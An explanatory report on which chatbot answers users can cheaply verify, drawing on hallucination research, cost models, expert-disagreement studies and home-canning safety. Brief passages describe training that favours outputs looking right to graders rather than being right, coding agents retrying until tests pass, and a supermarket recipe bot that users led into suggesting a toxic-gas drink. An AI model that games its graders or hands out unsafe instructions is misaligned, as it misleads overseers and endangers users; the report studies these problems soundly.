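# Which AI answers users can cheaply check, and what that means for safe deployment

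## What checking a model's answer means

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use through a chat window. Language models sometimes give wrong answers, and how much a wrong answer matters depends partly on whether the user can find the mistake before acting on it. Finding the mistake is much easier for some requests than for others. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a particular output is correct.

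Four people make ordinary requests to a chatbot. One asks for a dinner recipe. Another asks for a short program that renames the photographs in a folder by date. The third, a tenant, pastes in a letter from a landlord, written in a language the tenant can't read, and asks for a translation. The fourth has a meeting next week and asks for a summary of a named person's career.

The cook can look for errors by reading the recipe, and an experienced cook will notice an absurd quantity of salt, but the main test is to make the dish and taste it, which takes an evening and some groceries. The owner of the photographs can copy ten of them into a spare folder, run the script and look at the new names, which takes a minute.

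The tenant's translation is harder to check, because a wrong move-out date reads as smoothly as the right one and nothing in the translated text reveals the error. The tenant needs someone who reads the other language, or a second translation program, which may make the same mistake. The career summary makes separate claims about a degree, some employers and a prize. An employer's website may confirm or refute one of them in seconds. There may be no public record of the prize, so failing to find one doesn't prove the claim false.

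All these people need a ground truth, which is the fact, source or result that determines whether an output is right or wrong. The tenant has one, the original letter, but cannot use it. The four cases differ in verification cost, which is the time, skill, access to evidence and waiting that a person needs to check one output.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), this text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so models stop making those errors as they grow. But a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns, so it can give a wrong date in the correct format.

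In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind that account, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and got three different wrong titles. One was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", supposedly from Harvard in 2005. It sounds real, and a reader who does not know Kalai's career has no reason to doubt it. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

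The same paper proves a lower limit on how often a model makes such errors straight after pretraining. Suppose a test consists half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. The model can serve as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the training text gave no clue to the dates, the model sorts them little better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one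 half and the lower limit on err is close to 100%. A related result covers facts that the training text rarely mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues describe producing valid output as harder, in a sense, than judging whether output is valid. Their theorem doesn't prove that checking is always easier than answering, because it compares the two tasks for one model with one body of training text. A person who checks an answer may have more resources than the model, like Kalai, who can look at a passport, or fewer, like the tenant, who cannot read the letter.

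Invented facts are only part of the problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff then scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The answers to many questions were good, but some presented outdated information as current, and others stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A reader in Glasgow who gets the English rule sees a confident answer with no sign that the rule may not apply in Scotland.

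### One output, and the system behind it

Verifying a single output is different from trusting the system that produced it. Someone who accepts a translation because the chatbot has usually been right has not verified the translation. Such trust may be sensible, as when people accept a pocket calculator's answer without redoing the sum. It stops being sensible when people rely on a system more than its performance warrants, which researchers call overreliance.

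To find out how much trust a system deserves, developers and outside testers ask it many questions with known answers and count the results. OpenAI reported figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 52%. The two models had similar accuracy, but when they did give an answer, the older one was wrong about 76% of the time and the newer one about 54%. Both error rates are reason for caution, but a user can only find out whether a particular answer is wrong by checking that answer.

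A company that runs tests of this kind before release can use the results to make decisions about deployment, which means offering a model to people for a given use. One company may offer a model to the public for any question, while a housing charity offers the same model to its clients only for translating letters. The charity would want to know about errors in the translated letters, and a score on factual questions would help it very little.

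"Checking" can also mean grading a model's answers during training. After pretraining, developers adjust the model in a stage called post-training, and much of this work relies on automatic scoring. A program grades the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program may compare each answer with a key, or it may itself be a model that developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use the grades to change the model, and no user is waiting for the answers.

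A high grade is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the standard tests developers tune their models for give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and graders that imitate human preferences pick up the same bias. Scores can then rise without the answers becoming more accurate.

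These measurements leave out the user. Church (2024), in *Emerging trends*, complained that his field mostly evaluates machines by themselves, when it would be more useful to know when to trust the machine and when a human should step in. He had asked a class at Northeastern University to write essays with the help of chatbots and web search. Several students cited the same survey of search algorithms, attributed to two real researchers. The survey did not exist, and clicking its link would have shown the students an unrelated paper by other people. A chatbot's test scores don't measure whether users can check an answer or whether they do.

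### Users, deployers and third parties

Errors do not always harm the person who could have caught them, so this report distinguishes three groups. The user asks for the output and usually acts on it. The deployer is the company or institution that decides to offer the model for a given use. A third party is anyone else an error can harm, such as the guests who eat the dinner or the person whose career the summary gets wrong.

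Deployers, users and the people described in an answer are not equally well placed to notice a mistake. A deployer can use thousands of test questions to measure the error rate, which is the share of outputs with an error that matters for the use, but does not normally read the answer that a particular tenant receives. The tenant can read that answer but does not have the deployer's statistics. The subject of a career summary may never learn that it exists, although she could correct it faster than anyone.

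Errors in scientific references can reach people other than the user who could have checked them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Few factual claims are easier to check than whether a cited paper exists. The researchers who used the models, the moderators of preprint sites, and the journals could all have checked, yet moderation and publication caught only a fraction of the errors, and the rest reached readers who had not used the models themselves.

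### An early list of suitable tasks

In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, linked its sensible use to checking. They warned that users could not tell when it was wrong unless they already knew the answer. They pointed to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, which had received thousands of incorrect answers written with ChatGPT's help. These answers were in the right style, so experts had to read them before anyone could take them down. Within a week the site banned such answers.

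Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless listed three kinds of task for which language models were already useful:

- tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program
- tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction
- tasks for which some part of the training data acts as a source of truth, such as translation

They defined the first of these rather narrowly. A programmer can generally confirm a bug once someone points it out. They were more hesitant about new code, because checking that it has no bugs might take longer than writing it by hand.

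They included translation on the list, but not as a task that a user can easily check. They reasoned that the web contains many pages in more than one language, and that a model can probably work out from these which text corresponds to which. That is a reason to expect good translations, but however good the model is, the tenant cannot read the original letter and so cannot tell a right date from a wrong one. The list therefore combines tasks like debugging, where the user can catch the errors, with translation, where the hope is that there will be few to catch. Writing fiction requires neither. How many errors to expect changes with each new model, but a user's ability to catch them depends much more on who the user is and what evidence they can get.

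Their judgement of the models themselves is now dated. They wrote that a failure rate of even 10% was too high for many applications, and thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which drew on a study of 1.5 million conversations.

Models have also become much more accurate. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. One expired finding, from Walters and Wilder in 2023, was that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. The same prompts now rarely produce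 fabricated citations, though some models still make them up. Models still hallucinate about niche subjects, but less than before.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports less encouraging results. The two results need not conflict, because Queen and Zou looked for works that do not exist, while the biomedical test also examined whether models gave the right bibliographic details for papers that do. A quick search for the title won't reveal errors in those details, so a reader has to compare the authors, year and journal.

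Models can fail even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%, so it failed at least once on roughly one easy question in thirteen.

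## What makes an answer cheap or costly to check

Even the best models get some easy questions wrong, so a person who receives an answer has to decide whether to check it. That decision depends partly on how difficult checking would be, which is determined by several factors that can vary independently. The tenant, for example, has the landlord's letter and wouldn't have to wait for anything, but lacks the one skill the check requires.

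### The components of verification cost

Active time is the time a user spends paying attention to a check. It is about a minute for the photo script and perhaps half an hour for a career summary with ten claims. Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, warns makers of AI products that, in the worst case, users must redo the work from scratch to verify it. Some checks take even longer. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. The checker has to find a source for every statement, including those the writer could make from memory.

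Skill means knowing enough about a task to recognise a right answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, treat it as a precondition of any check and connect it with older research on how groups solve problems. In that research, the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos set out the conditions for one member of a group to demonstrate an answer to the rest. The group must share a language or a mathematical system and have enough information to reach a solution. Members who can't solve the problem must still know enough to recognise a solution, and the solver needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. A crossword usually meets these conditions, but the tenant's translation does not.

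Even a skilled checker may not have access to the information needed to verify an answer. For example, a retired personnel manager knows which file would confirm a stranger's job title, but the employer won't let them see it.

Feedback delay is the time between using an output and learning whether it was right. The script's owner waits a few seconds and the cook waits an evening. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a general population.

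Coverage is the share of the output that a user must check. Suppose a model copies the end date out of each of 400 contracts and gets four of them wrong. Someone who compares 20 randomly chosen contracts with the model's list has less than a one in five chance of finding an error. A user who needs every date to be right has to check all 400.

Finally, a check may be one-sided, meaning that it can show an output is wrong or show it is right, but not both. If the photo script misnames one of ten test pictures, it is faulty, but if it names all ten correctly, it may still fail on an eleventh with no stored date. A search for the stranger's prize can confirm the claim by finding her name on a list of winners, but finding nothing doesn't show that the claim is false.

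### A path through a maze

Fok and Weld explain one-sided checks with a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system recommends "yes" or "no". If the system gives only that answer, the person can trust it, ignore it, or solve the maze unaided. If the system also draws a path, the person can verify a "yes" by tracing the path and confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. This takes time in proportion to the path's length, while solving the maze from scratch may mean trying every branch.

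If the drawn line crosses a wall, that path is bad, but another may exist, so the answer "yes" may still be right. When the system answers "no", there is no path to draw, so it would have to offer different evidence, such as an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit.

Fok and Weld draw a comparison with a family of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. One is to decide whether the dots of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked dots match. With every known method, the time needed to find such a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A network of 100 dots has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once, which takes 300 glances for a network with 300 links. The finished colouring is a certificate, evidence that makes a "yes" quick to confirm. Here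 too, a faulty colouring doesn't show that no good one exists.

The resemblance is loose, because a computer solves an ordinary maze quickly and only a person with a pencil finds the search slow. That hardly matters for users, who benefit when confirming an answer takes them much less effort than finding it themselves.

A small change to the question can make the answer harder to check. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person wants the nearest. If the system recommends one and draws a path to it, the person can see that this exit is reachable but not whether another is closer. Fok and Weld conjecture, but have not tested, that a single path would not help people here and that the shortest paths to all three exits would. Even then, people would have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit, because a drawn path can't prove that there is no shorter one.

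Fok and Weld place tasks along a spectrum. Puzzles like the original maze are near one end. They argue that a system which drew only 90% of the path would still save enough effort to be useful, so a check needn't be complete. Tasks in which nothing visible determines the outcome are at the other end. Evidence that looks similar can belong at different points on the spectrum. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If it classifies a film review as favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may conclude that the film was disappointing.

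### Whether checking is easier than doing

Checking is easier than doing for mazes, colourings, passwords and equations, but these examples come from a selected group. They belong to the class NP, which consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so they are weak evidence that checking is generally easier than doing.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, since a program that prints one word will do. Deciding whether somebody else's program eventually stops can be very hard, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do it for every program. Multiplying two large prime numbers is also easy, but a person who sees only the product would struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

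One reply is that buyers can refuse answers that are hard to check. A customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can return it and ask for one that clearly will, or for a proof that it will. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that is too close to call, can ask for more sand.

Refusal works less well if someone has hidden a flaw on purpose, or if training has favoured outputs that look right to the checker. The checker then has to rule out every possible flaw, since missing even one means the check has failed. Confirming a reported security hole is much easier than establishing that a program has none. Defenders of delegation are reassured that reported holes are easy to confirm, because a second system can report them. Sceptics reply that fixing every reported hole doesn't show that none remain.

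Everyday experience doesn't settle the dispute either. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, but journals don't require reviewers to find every mistake. And people would rarely know they had missed a flaw they can't recognise, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws don't exist. A fairer test is to look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to notice, in fields where the truth eventually comes out.

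A chatbot's user is much better off if they can refuse an answer and get one that is easier to check. The owner of the photographs can ask for a simpler script and will recognise one when they see it, but if the tenant asks for a clearer translation, they will be no better able to judge it than the first.

### What waiting costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the cost of checking into a formula. They are economists, and they want to know which tasks a firm can hand to AI systems and still afford to oversee. In words,

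cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The delay ranges from milliseconds for a compile error to years for an investment in a young company. Experience is in the denominator because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But the wage also rises with experience, and may rise proportionally more. If a checker with twice the experience charges two and a half times as much, the check costs a quarter more even though it is quicker.

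Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even when the check itself is quick. Suppose a parish clerk asks a chatbot how many people will live in the village in ten years, then compares the answer with the census. The comparison takes five minutes, but the formula multiplies the clerk's wage by ten years. Catalini and colleagues anticipate the objection that this looks odd. In their account, verification includes the whole period in which an error can go undetected while somebody is responsible for the result. An investor, for example, is responsible for years, however few hours the monitoring takes.

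They are right about the investor, but a wage is a poor measure of the harm from waiting. If a script that backs up photographs silently skips some of them, each month the owner doesn't notice adds to the pictures that a broken disk would destroy. The value of those pictures doesn't depend on the owner's hourly wage. The clerk has staked nothing on the forecast and so loses nothing by waiting.

Dividing by experience also conflates the work of checking an answer with the delay before it can be checked. An experienced investor may make a good early prediction that a company will fail, but that is a second forecast, not yet a check on the first. Experience also helps little when an employer has locked the file away. The formula works best where expert judgment can replace a slow test, as when a cook spots the excess salt in a recipe before lighting the stove. Elsewhere, it is clearer to treat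 the delay separately from the work and measure it by the losses that can build up before the truth comes out.

In the same model, a task counts as verifiable only if checking it costs less than a budget, the most anyone would pay for safety on that task. The budget can be derived for a single user.

### When a check is worth making

Let p be the error rate, d the detection rate (the chance that a check catches an existing error), L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of the check.

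A user who never checks loses p × L on average. A user who checks pays c every time and still loses L when the check misses an error, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper policy when

c < p × d × L

The rule assumes that a user who finds an error avoids the whole loss and that the check raises no false alarms. If correcting an error takes time or money, that amount is subtracted from L.

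In an invented example, one photo script in twenty has a serious fault, so p is 0.05. Trying the script on copied pictures reveals nine in ten of these faults, so d is 0.9. Losing the names and order of the originals would cost the owner $200 in time and annoyance. The check is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $200, or $9. For someone who values an hour at $30, a one-minute trial costs 50 cents and is well worth running. Reading the code line by line for half an hour costs $15 and isn't worth it, unless it would protect against something worse than muddled file names.

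Suppose the fourth user's career summary claims that the person lost a job for misconduct. Let p again be 0.05, and let d be 0.5 because the public record is patchy. If the claim is false, the user will suffer $5 worth of embarrassment at the meeting, so the check is worth 12.5 cents to the user and justifies about 15 seconds of work. But the false claim may also cost the person it describes a contract worth $2,000. With that loss included, the check is worth about $50, or an hour and forty minutes of work. A user who skips the check has calculated their own interest correctly, but the larger loss falls on someone who had no part in the decision.

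Delay affects this rule independently of the wage. A check that gives its result after the user has acted can't prevent the loss from that act, so its d is zero for that decision. For example, a cook who first tastes a sauce when the guests do is too late to fix it for that dinner, but can use the result to improve the next one.

The rule also means that a better model may not reduce the share of scripts with undetected faults. If 5% of scripts are faulty, every user runs the trial, and it catches 90% of the faults, then 0.5% of scripts have undetected faults. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the trial is worth only 90 cents, and many users may reasonably stop running it. If all of them stop, 0.5% of scripts still have undetected faults, although the users have saved time.

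Even a system that is usually wrong can be worth using if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories with help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. If both can always tell when the system is right, and do the work themselves when it isn't, Avery's accuracy rises to 82% and Blake's to 55%. These gains are small, and Avery and Blake still have to sort nine pictures in ten themselves, so using the system makes sense only if each check takes almost no time or effort.

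### Six ways an error comes to light

The components describe a check in detail, but a rough classification only requires knowing how a user would find out that something was wrong.

| How an error comes to light | Example | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| By looking | A picture for a party invitation | Very little for a single picture |
| By running | A script that renames photographs | A safe trial, and the cases it misses |
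| By consulting a source | The year of someone's degree | Finding the source and gaining access |
| By redoing the work | A count of the complaints in 400 emails | As much effort as the task itself |
| By waiting | A sales forecast | Losses before the result is known |
| By no agreed test | A proposal for research | Competent judges disagree |

Tasks can be grouped by the easiest method of checking that would reveal the errors that matter for the intended use. Users can check a recipe by cooking it and code by executing it, which are both ways of running the output, but they usually need a source to check a translation or a claim about a person.

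Images are among the easiest answers to check if the user only wants something pleasant to look at. Anyone can see at once that a hand has six fingers. Catalini and colleagues think that such quick checks explain why images, chat and short pieces of code were among the first uses of AI to spread widely. A diagram of the bones in the hand is harder to check, because a reader who doesn't know anatomy needs a textbook to see that one is missing.

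How hard arithmetic is to check depends on the tools available. Wei classes the addition of two 900-digit numbers as a task that takes as long to check as to do. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) puts simple calculations among the easy cases, since a calculator can verify them. Both are correct, because redoing the work is slow by hand and almost instant with a reliable calculator. A person working by hand can also catch some errors by dividing each number by nine and comparing the remainders. The remainders of the two numbers being added must sum to the remainder of the total, or to nine more than it. A mismatch proves an error, but a match proves very little, because mistakes such as swapping two digits leave the remainder unchanged.

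Links are in the third row, and the same essay recommends clicking a link to see whether it is real. Clicking is a good way to catch an invented page, but users have to read some of a real page to see whether it supports the claim beside the link.

Facts extracted from a few documents are easy to check, but checking gets harder as the number of documents grows. If the model lists a contract's end date and the page it came from, a clerk can compare the two in seconds. But if the model overlooks a clause, the clerk has no page reference to follow and has to reread the contracts to find the omission. So even in a well-referenced list, missing entries may take much longer to find than false ones.

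Users can't check a forecast until the outcome is known, and sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right. A dry day doesn't prove that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong. Fok and Weld make a similar point with two loan applicants whose files are identical. One repays and the other defaults, so the same advice about both looks right in one case and wrong in the other. A long run of such forecasts can show how far to trust the system that made them, but not how far to trust any single one.

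A task's class depends on who is checking and how much there is to check, as well as on the task itself. The tenant's bilingual neighbour can check the translation by reading it. One person can check a product photograph at a glance, but checking ten thousand requires a whole department. Preparation can also move a task into an easier class. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program, which turn a tedious reading job into a quick comparison. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers would help someone check an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer might not be on it.

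Wei is too generous in another example, the claim that any layperson can quickly verify that a large website works. A layperson can see that the pages load and the buttons respond, but can't tell by clicking around whether the site is leaking its users' passwords.

A task can also look impossible to check just because the attempts at it are poor. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from across three years of development to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade.

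### Research proposals, where experts disagree

The last row of the table needs some evidence, because people can say there is "no agreed test" without having looked for one. Some parts of research do have a test. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts fixed research problems and measured how well they chose experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score depended on the results, so judging the choices required running the experiments, which took up to 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts.

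Choices about which problem deserves the effort are harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) tried to score them for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They used a model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

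Before discussion, another researcher agreed with a given preference between two proposals 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experienced researchers match the chosen answers 77% of the time. Because those pairs were selected for a clear preference, a user who asks a model for research ideas and shows them to one colleague gets a judgement closer to chance.

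The best model in the August test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others scored too close to 50% to be distinguished from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

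Some of the human disagreement may be due to haste. A commenter on LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule, which gave the researchers 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals.

Using recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing the earlier work. More time to read closely and consult sources would probably fix these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, which someone could test by running an experiment and waiting for the result. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance,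 novelty and feasibility differently. These disagreements fit the last row of the table most securely, because an experiment can't settle how much novelty is worth. A task that seems to have no test often includes parts that can be tested.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

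### Where errors may persist

The cost of checking may also influence which errors exist in the first place. Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law: the more easily a grader can check solutions to a task, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, the technical name for training on automatic grades. Wei lists five properties that help:

- people agree on what a good solution is
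- checking one solution takes seconds
- it is possible to check many solutions at once
- the grade closely follows real quality
- grades can rank solutions by how good they are, and don't just pass or fail them

Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best, suits problems whose answers are easy to check. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones. A computer can immediately measure the size of each hexagon AlphaEvolve proposes.

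As evidence for the law, Wei observes that models have solved most of the tests researchers have set them, and that those tests are easy to grade. He also notes that a hard-to-grade test is unlikely to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because results almost entirely from easy-to-grade tasks can't show how models do on tasks that are hard to grade. The contrast between TasteVal and TASTE is more informative, although the two differ in much besides ease of grading. A model also can't score very high on TASTE when experts reach only 77%.

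Developers have good reason to choose tasks whose results are easy to grade. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public tests could measure success. On tasks without such tests, people judging the work might miss an agent's errors. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving agents tasks with a number to improve and letting people decide which numbers are worth improving.

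If the law holds, training should remove errors fastest from tasks that are easy to check, where users could have caught many of the errors themselves. Errors should last longer on tasks that are hard to check, where users are least likely to find them. Wei does not draw this conclusion. Automatic checks while a model is working have a similar effect. A coding system that runs its tests and tries again until they pass will deliver programs whose remaining faults are ones that those tests miss, so a user who runs the same tests again won't find them.

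The developer who trains a model and the person who uses it can check different things. A developer can buy thousands of professional translations and grade a model against them, so translation may improve quickly even though a user who doesn't know the language can't verify it. A user knows immediately whether a birthday poem suits her mother, but the developer has no answer key for that. The errors most likely to last are those that neither can easily detect, such as a false detail about a private person whose records are closed, or advice that will take ten years to prove bad.

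## Recipes and other instructions that are tested by following them

Errors of that sort seem unlikely to last in a dinner recipe, because the cook can taste the result the same evening. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Rise of the chatbot cook*, Google markets its assistant Gemini as a tool to talk to while cooking, and OpenAI has advertised ChatGPT as a sous chef.

Many bad recipes fail harmlessly. Briefly's *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, describes AI-written instructions to bake Christmas cakes for three to four hours, long enough to turn some into charcoal. Some bakers may doubt the time when they read it, and the rest will notice the mistake when they smell the cake burning.

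### What tasting can't reveal

Botulism is different because, according to Food Safety News' *Home canning season is here* (2026), nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin that causes it. The bacterium that makes the toxin can grow in badly canned food, and the toxin can paralyse the muscles people use to breathe. The illness is rare but can kill. North Dakota Farm Bureau's *Safety rules for home food preservation* warns people not to taste badly canned food to find out whether it is safe, because even a small taste could be fatal.

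Tasting also fails the rule that a check's burden should be less than p × d × L. Because a taste can kill, its expected harm to someone who will eat the jar's contents alone is at least p × L. The detection rate d is at most 1, so p × d × L can't exceed p × L. Tasting would therefore fail the rule even if it always revealed the toxin, which it never does.

The University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *Canning 101* lists odd smells, spurting liquid and cotton-like mould as signs of spoilage. These are reasons to throw a jar away, but a jar without them may still be unsafe.

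A canning mistake that looks trivial can make a jar of food dangerous. A cook can process jam or pickles in boiling water, but green beans need a pressure canner because they lack the acid that keeps bacteria from growing (Franklin County Times, *Safe canning starts with research, tested recipes*, 2026). The National Center for Home Food Preservation, an American source of tested recipes, tells people to add bottled lemon juice, citric acid or vinegar to every jar of tomatoes. A cook could easily mistake the lemon juice for a flavouring and leave it out.

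A correct canning recipe can still produce an unsafe jar if an ingredient isn't acidic enough, and someone who checks only the recipe would miss the problem. Home canners need vinegar of 5% acidity, but Ohio State University's *Safe at home* reports that shops sometimes sell 4% vinegar near the canning supplies. The Calhoun Journal warns that white peaches aren't acidic enough for recipes meant for yellow ones.

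Other foods make people ill soon enough for them to identify the cause, but only after they have eaten the food. Red kidney beans contain a toxin that boiling destroys but a slow cooker may not. People who eat them undercooked usually start vomiting within hours. Some infections take much longer. *Cook It Right* cites a reminder from the US Department of Agriculture that symptoms can appear a week after a contaminated meal. By then the household has eaten about twenty other meals and may blame the wrong one.

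Tasting a dish also may not show the cook whether it is safe for someone else. Lehigh Valley Health Network advises parents never to give honey to babies under a year old, because it can cause infant botulism. A parent can't detect that danger by tasting the baby's honeyed porridge. Allergens pose a similar problem. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* describes a test in which an older version of ChatGPT mostly left out the allergens it was supposed to avoid, but included almond milk in a nut-free diet. Anyone could catch that mistake by reading the ingredients, but only the person with the allergy would discover it by tasting the food, which could harm them.

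### One recipe, line by line

Suppose a chatbot writes a recipe for chicken and bean stew with cornbread and garlic oil, and labels it nut-free. The recipe has six faults.

| Line of the recipe | What is wrong | Who would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Add four tablespoons of salt | Several times too much | An ordinary cook, by reading |
| Bake the cornbread for two hours | It will burn | An ordinary cook, by reading or by smell |
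| Put soaked kidney beans in a slow cooker on low | The beans may never boil | A trained cook |
| Fry the chicken until brown, then serve | Colour doesn't show how hot the middle is | A trained cook, who would look up the temperature |
| Stir in two spoonfuls of pesto | Many brands contain cashews | Anyone who reads the label with the allergy in mind |
| Cover raw garlic with oil and keep it in a cupboard for a month | Botulism bacteria can grow without air | Someone with food-safety guidance |

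An ordinary cook is most likely to catch the errors with the salt and the cornbread, which would only spoil dinner, and less likely to catch the other four, each of which could put someone in hospital.

With a thermometer, the cook can find out whether the chicken is undercooked before anyone eats it. Looking at the meat is less reliable. Ben Chapman, a food-safety researcher at North Carolina State University, told the student newspaper Technician that a hamburger may still be pink after reaching a safe temperature or turn brown before reaching it. Britain's Food Standards Agency says the middle of the food should stay at 70°C for two minutes, 75°C for 30 seconds or 80°C for six seconds.

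The garlic is harder to check at home. The University of Georgia's *How to Safely Make Infused Oils* gives a method for soaking garlic in acid until its pH is 4.2 or lower, after which the infused oil can be stored at room temperature. No cook can taste the difference between a pH of 4.2 and a less acidic 4.8, so the practical check is to compare the recipe with a tested one.

### Poisonous drinks, a salt substitute and a jar of garlic

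In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched a web tool that turned leftovers into recipes. Customers had to enter at least three ingredients, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine* reports that the tool first drew attention for unappetising ideas such as an "oreo vegetable stir-fry", and that people then entered household products.

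The political commentator Liam Hehir posted one of the results, an "aromatic water mix". TechHQ's *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy* reports that the tool recommended serving it chilled as a refreshing drink, although making it would release poisonous gas. Some press reports identified the gas as chlorine, others as chloramine. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) described recipes other users found, including a sandwich spread with ant poison.

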